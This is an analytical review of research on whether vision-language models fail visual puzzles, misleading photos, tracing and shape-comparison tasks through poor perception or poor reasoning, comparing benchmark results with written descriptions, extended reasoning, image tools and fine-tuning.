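One explanation is that models fail to perceive what is in the image. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues designed BlindTest in 2024 to test models' ability "to see (not reasoning)", and Kanade and Ganu conclude that models can reason "but they still struggle to see".

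Another explanation is that models register the details and then combine them badly or ignore them. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) and *Hidden in plain sight* both explain one kind of failure this way. Probes in the latter found the visual information in models that answered near chance. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) expect errors of both kinds and try to count them.

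A few researchers think perception and reasoning can't be separated, because looking is a sequence of steps. To follow a rope through a tangle, a person looks at one stretch, decides where the rope goes next, and looks there. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, call this active observation, and Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, call a similar ability nonlocal visual reasoning.

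The explanations lead one to expect different results:

| Help | The model doesn't register the detail | It registers the detail but reasons badly | Looking takes several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct written description | Large gain | Little gain | Gain only if words can hold what the question needs |
| More reasoning | Little gain | Large gain | Gain only if the model returns to the image as it reasons |
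| Tool for zooming and cropping | Gain if the detail is small | Little gain | Gain if the model chooses each view from what it found in the last |
| Training on the task | Gain mainly if training changes the vision encoder | Gain even if the encoder stays frozen | Gain that carries over to other tasks with the same steps |

### Right answers from misread pictures

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model read the picture correctly. Kanade and Ganu checked by hand the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, on 150 logic puzzles made of simple shapes. In 29.0% of its correct answers, the reasoning contained an error about the picture, and only 54.8% had no error of any kind. These percentages are consistent with as few as 31 correct answers (9/31 and 17/31), so 29% is a rough figure. Some of the misread details may also have been irrelevant to the puzzle.

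Kanade and Ganu's benchmark, Do You See Me, tests perception on its own. It has 2,612 questions about computer-generated drawings and 3D scenes, such as how many triangles a cluttered picture contains or which option completes a partly drawn shape. In the version published in 2026, fifteen people averaged 95.83%. The abstract puts the best models below 50%, but the detailed results give Gemini 2.0 Flash 56.0% on the drawings and 53.1% on the 3D scenes. Part of the gap of about 40 points between people and Gemini comes from the benchmark's design, because Kanade and Ganu set the difficulty range by observing where GPT-4o began to fail often.

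They also turned one counting task into multiple choice, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 23.2% to 41.8%. They attribute the gain to the model exploiting cues in the options, but guessing explains it just as well. A model that answers 23.2% of the questions correctly and guesses among four options on the rest would score 0.232 + 0.768 × 0.25 = 42.4%.

### Giving the model a correct description

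VRIQ has 1,391 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and some with realistic pictures. For 209 of the realistic ones, people checked and corrected a description of everything visible that doesn't reveal the rule or the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues first had each model describe the puzzle itself and then answer, and used GPT-5.2 to compare the model's description with the checked one. The last column of the table follows from their other figures:

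| Model | All answers right | Description right | Answers right after a right description | Answers right after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |

When the three older models gave a faulty description, their answers were no better than guessing. For the two models from 2026, a faulty description made almost no difference. They may have used details of the picture that they didn't write down, or the grader, GPT-5.2, may have been too strict. It marked only 32 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 209 descriptions as faulty, and it disagreed with human graders on about 17 of the 209 (8.1%).

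The two newer models made most of their mistakes after describing the puzzle correctly (16 of 19 for Claude Opus 5 and 21 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol). On these puzzles, poor reasoning explains more of the remaining errors than poor perception. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left puzzles about rotating figures and 3D shapes out of this set of 209 because no description could capture them faithfully. On the abstract 3D puzzles, the three 2026 models they tested averaged 34.6%, while people scored 85.0%.

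Next they gave the three older models the checked description together with the picture. On puzzles about continuing a sequence, LLaVA-1.6 gained 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 38.3% to 66.7%, so misreading had caused many of their errors. GPT-4o, which had already described most pictures correctly, gained only 2.0 to 5.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got 43% of the odd-one-out puzzles wrong even with the correct description, which suggests a failure of reasoning.

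This is a better test than the one on BLINK, where GPT-4V wrote the descriptions and often misplaced the marks. A model can't describe a picture more accurately than it perceives it. Kanade and Ganu saw this when they asked models to redraw a picture as code before answering a question about it. The drawings often had wrong shapes, orientations or positions, and accuracy on the questions generally stayed the same or fell.

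### Thinking longer

Kanade and Ganu argue that step-by-step reasoning helps when words can hold what the picture shows and hurts when they can't. The difference between GPT-4o and o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, fits this account (accuracy on the drawings, in percent):

| Task | Easy to put into words | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read letters that are hard to make out | yes | 32.4 | 53.7 |
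| Answer questions about objects in a grid | yes | 27.4 | 35.2 |
| Find the identical group among slightly altered ones | no | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| Complete a partly drawn shape | no | 56.9 | 49.5 |

The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kanade and Ganu also compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from the same models and report the same split.

*BLINK-Twice* tests reasoning on misleading photos. In one, a man stands in front of a tree and the leaves look like his hair. The benchmark has 345 such photos, and for some of them an edited version in which the opposite answers are right. The table compares models with versions that reason first. A group consists of a photo and its edited version with two yes-or-no questions each, and all four answers have to be right:

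| Model | Single questions | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 50.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | 54.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.1 | 6.1 |
| QVQ-72B, which adds reasoning to Qwen2-VL | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 66.7 | 26.9 |

Reasoning raised every score, but the scores started very low. A model that ignored the photos would average about 50%, whatever its bias toward yes or no. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.4% without reasoning, so the photos led it to wrong answers, as they are meant to. Reasoning raised its score only to chance level, so it apparently stopped the photos from misleading the model but added little understanding.

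*BLINK-Twice* then let models see the image a second time before they answered. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version improved notably. Gemini 2.0 Flash had read the photos poorly at first, and in one photo it found a raised phone only on the second look. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained little. Because the second look came in a second turn of the conversation, part of the gain may come from the extra chance to reconsider. The paper concludes that models which reason in words still depend on what they perceive at the start. QVQ-72B averaged more than 950 tokens per answer, while the annotated solutions need fewer than 100.

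A model that writes "let me check the image again" may not actually do so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tests such claims, and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1% on the test as the model kept following the text it had already written. Accuracy returned almost to its earlier level when the user explicitly intervened, and the paper concludes that the model could look again but didn't do so on its own.

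More reasoning improved the scores of the newest models in these studies only slightly. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high, its average score rose 3.6 points on the abstract puzzles, to 70.9%, and only 0.9 points on the realistic ones. They ran each setting once, so differences this small could be noise.

Reasoning seems to change which errors remain. *Seeing Is Solving* compares models on visual mathematics problems. The best reasoning models scored in the mid-50s, and models without extended reasoning scored between the mid-30s and the low 40s. The researchers reviewed 83 problems by hand and found that the models without extended reasoning failed most often by misreading the figure.

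### When looking takes several steps

Berman and Deng built three tasks that require more than a single glance, each with easier or harder variants as controls. One of the researchers scored between 99.5% and 100% on the main version of each.

The comparison task shows a model two images. The first contains an object made of several geometric shapes, and the model has to say whether the second shows the same object, perhaps turned or resized, or whether one of its parts has moved separately. In the main version, all the parts touch, and no model did significantly better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points when the parts did not have to touch, or when the object reappeared in the same position and at the same size.

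That improvement suggests that stepwise looking is not the only obstacle. A person has to look back and forth between the images whether or not the parts touch, but these three models did better when the parts could be separate. They apparently treat a connected object as one thing and lose track of how its parts are arranged. They still scored more than 25 points below humans on every version, and many of the other models did not beat chance on any version.

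The search task shows a grid of colored shapes, each labeled with the name of another shape. The model starts at one shape, such as a blue square, reads its label, goes to the shape it names, and reports the color of the shape it reaches after two to four steps. Guessing succeeds 9% of the time. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$, so a model that is 80% reliable at each step should fall from 64% accuracy at two steps to 41% at four. Only o4-mini showed a clear decline like this. Most models scored close to chance at every length, which suggests that they weren't following the labels. The three models that Berman and Deng checked each read a label in the grid correctly 20 times out of 20, so reading the labels was not the problem.

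A person who reaches a label for a shape that isn't in the grid knows that something went wrong. Berman and Deng didn't see any model react to this clue.

In the tracing task, a model has to say which component a wire leads to. Models did best when every wire had its own color, a version that can be solved by matching the colors at the two ends. When all wires were the same color, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. For o4-mini, each additional crossing roughly halved the odds of a right answer when the wires were the same color, but had almost no effect when the colors differed. This is what one would expect from a model that traces lines, but badly. Crossings made no clear difference for most models, so those models were probably using shortcuts such as distance and color.

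The final version of the study also tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, they score barely above chance on two of the variants.

Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to 17 tasks in a benchmark called ActiveVision. The tasks include counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo and following a rope past labeled points. A program creates an exact layout of random curves and shapes, too complex to describe briefly, and an image generator then turns it into a realistic photo. The generator could have introduced mistakes, but three people averaged 96.1%, so the answer key must be nearly always right.

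The models did far worse. On 85 questions, five per task, GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right at its highest reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 got two questions right, the same number as without the images. Its highest effort cost nearly a hundred times as much as no reasoning and produced seven more right answers. Spending 31 times as much per question did not improve Claude Fable 5's score.

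The errors had three patterns:

- Models undercounted, and missed a larger share the more there was to count.
- When two panels differed slightly, models usually called them the same. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference.
- On the three tasks that require listing what a route passes, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. No model got a whole route right in any of the 18 test runs.

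Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models lack active observation, but the tracing errors point to a more basic problem, that the models are unreliable even at single steps. A model that was right 90% of the time at each step would complete a six-step route 53% of the time, and most of its failures would come after the first step. These models failed at the start. To show that the sequence itself is the problem, one would need models that answer questions about a single crossing correctly and still lose the route.

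### Zooming, cropping and writing code

The cleanest comparison of a model with and without tools comes from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who ran o3 on all their puzzles both ways. With tools, it could crop, zoom and rotate the image and run its own code (accuracy in percent):

| Puzzle | Realistic, no tools | Realistic, tools | Abstract, no tools | Abstract, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 48.6 | 96.4 | 23.8 | 35.2 |
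| Rotated figures | 40.2 | 91.8 | 41.9 | 68.2 |
| Patterns in a grid | 62.3 | 75.3 | 35.5 | 46.8 |
| Odd one out | 59.1 | 69.8 | 31.1 | 52.8 |
| Sequences | 69.0 | 80.0 | 36.8 | 48.9 |
| Average | 55.8 | 82.7 | 33.8 | 50.4 |

On the realistic 3D puzzles, o3 with tools matched people, who scored 96.7%. Because o3 had all the tools at once, the experiment can't show whether it gained from a closer look or from calculation. The gain on rotated figures suggests that calculation may have helped, since a program can rotate an image and compare it with the options pixel by pixel, so the model would not have to judge the match visually.

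The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could also write and run code, and they had up to about 15 minutes per image on average:

| Model | Without tools | With code | Tracing tasks, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 37.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 24.7 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 50.6 | 40 |
| People | 96.1 | | 100 |

Code helped most with comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits. No agent solved any of the five pictures of tangled loops.

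The agents' mistakes show why tools don't replace perception. In a picture of a hedge maze, an agent wrote code to separate the hedges from the paths. The code classified a shadowed stretch of hedge as a path, falsely connecting two openings. The agent then looked at the resulting route drawn over the maze and accepted it, though a person would have seen that it ran through the hedge. Similarly, on questions about small objects, Sugiyama, Koga and Nishijima (2025) found in *VisTRA* that models that accepted the output of a zoom or detection tool without checking it tended to be less accurate.

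More inspection doesn't reliably improve answers either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models code and image tools for 161 questions about scientific images and counts a question as solved only if all three attempts are right. On November 6, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often.

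One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, which a model has to read off a scale at the side of the image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range, 40–50 kDa, after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also got it right, taking 18 turns to measure the scale and calculate the weight. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views with grids and guide lines. It then answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label "22" instead of the spot next to it. More views couldn't correct this, because it measured the wrong thing in each one.

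In Scale Labs' tests on tasks that call for image tools, GPT-5 did better than o3 even though it used its tools less often (10,212 times versus 16,116). Between 70% and 82% of the failures Scale Labs analyzed were perception errors, even with the tools available.

A model may inspect an image more often because the image is hard for it, so these comparisons between models don't show that inspection is useless. When the same model answers the same questions with and without tools, as o3 did, tools help a great deal. But DeepEyes-7B did worse on POPE's hardest questions when it zoomed in, so the benefit depends on the task.

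### Training on visual tasks

Kanade and Ganu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new questions like those in their benchmark. Its average score rose from 40.9% to 51.8%, still 44 points below people. They conclude that more data of the same kind won't be enough, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model and one training run. The squiggle training in *VLMs Need Words* made an even smaller model almost perfect at its task with far fewer examples. Part of the difference may be that it taught a single skill, while Kanade and Ganu's fine-tuning covered many at once.

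The more important question is whether such gains carry over to new tasks. The squiggle training carried over well to mazes but barely to unnamed points in photos. *CAVE* (2026) reports wider transfer. It trains a model to gather evidence scattered across an image, giving it credit for useful intermediate steps as well as the final answer. On a combination of Tunnel Vision, BabyVision and a third benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 33.3%, against 29.6% for a version that used only one of the credit signals. It was also best or second best among the models compared on six general benchmarks.

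The improvement is real but small. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.1% on the same combination without this training, while GPT-5.2 scored 61.8% and people scored 98.3%. Good results on general benchmarks show that the training did no harm elsewhere, but many of those benchmarks may not need step-by-step search. A stricter test would be to train a model only on tracing wires, then check whether it gets better at comparing objects.

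### Where the dispute is about a word

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of perception. Zhang and colleagues count following a rope as perception, although it takes many steps and requires remembering one's place. Someone who limits perception to what can be seen in a single glance would call a failure at this task a reasoning failure. Similarly, if a probe can find a detail in a model's vectors but the model's answer doesn't reflect it, one researcher may say that the model saw the detail and another that it didn't, though both would predict the same scores. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of failures to perception, and a narrower definition would lower that share without changing what the models got right.

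Other disagreements are factual, and the answer depends on the task. When a picture can be described in words, as in VRIQ's sequences and odd-one-out puzzles, the best models describe it correctly and still make mistakes, so bad reasoning is the better explanation. For older and smaller models on the same puzzles, misreading the picture matters at least as much, because they improved a lot when given a correct description.

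Models get misleading photos wrong because of their first impression. A second look helped the models that had read the photos poorly, while longer reasoning alone mostly brought them back to chance. This supports the idea that models need to return to the image, as does the test of whether they really re-check it.

On tangled lines and loops, neither reasoning nor code brings models up to human performance, and they go wrong almost immediately. This is the strongest evidence that they don't perceive the detail, and it fits the probe results, in which encoders lost track of a path when others ran close by. The explanation that models fail at tracing step by step is more plausible for Tunnel Vision's single-colored wires, at least for o4-mini, whose errors grew with the number of crossings.

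Failures at comparing shapes are harder to classify as perception or reasoning errors. Code helps a lot, so the image file contains the necessary information and the models can interpret the question. Without code, they can't reliably judge whether two outlines match. The weakness could be in the vision encoder or in the language model that processes its output. Fine-tuning with the encoder frozen would help distinguish these possibilities, because a large gain would mean that the encoder already captured the outlines well enough.
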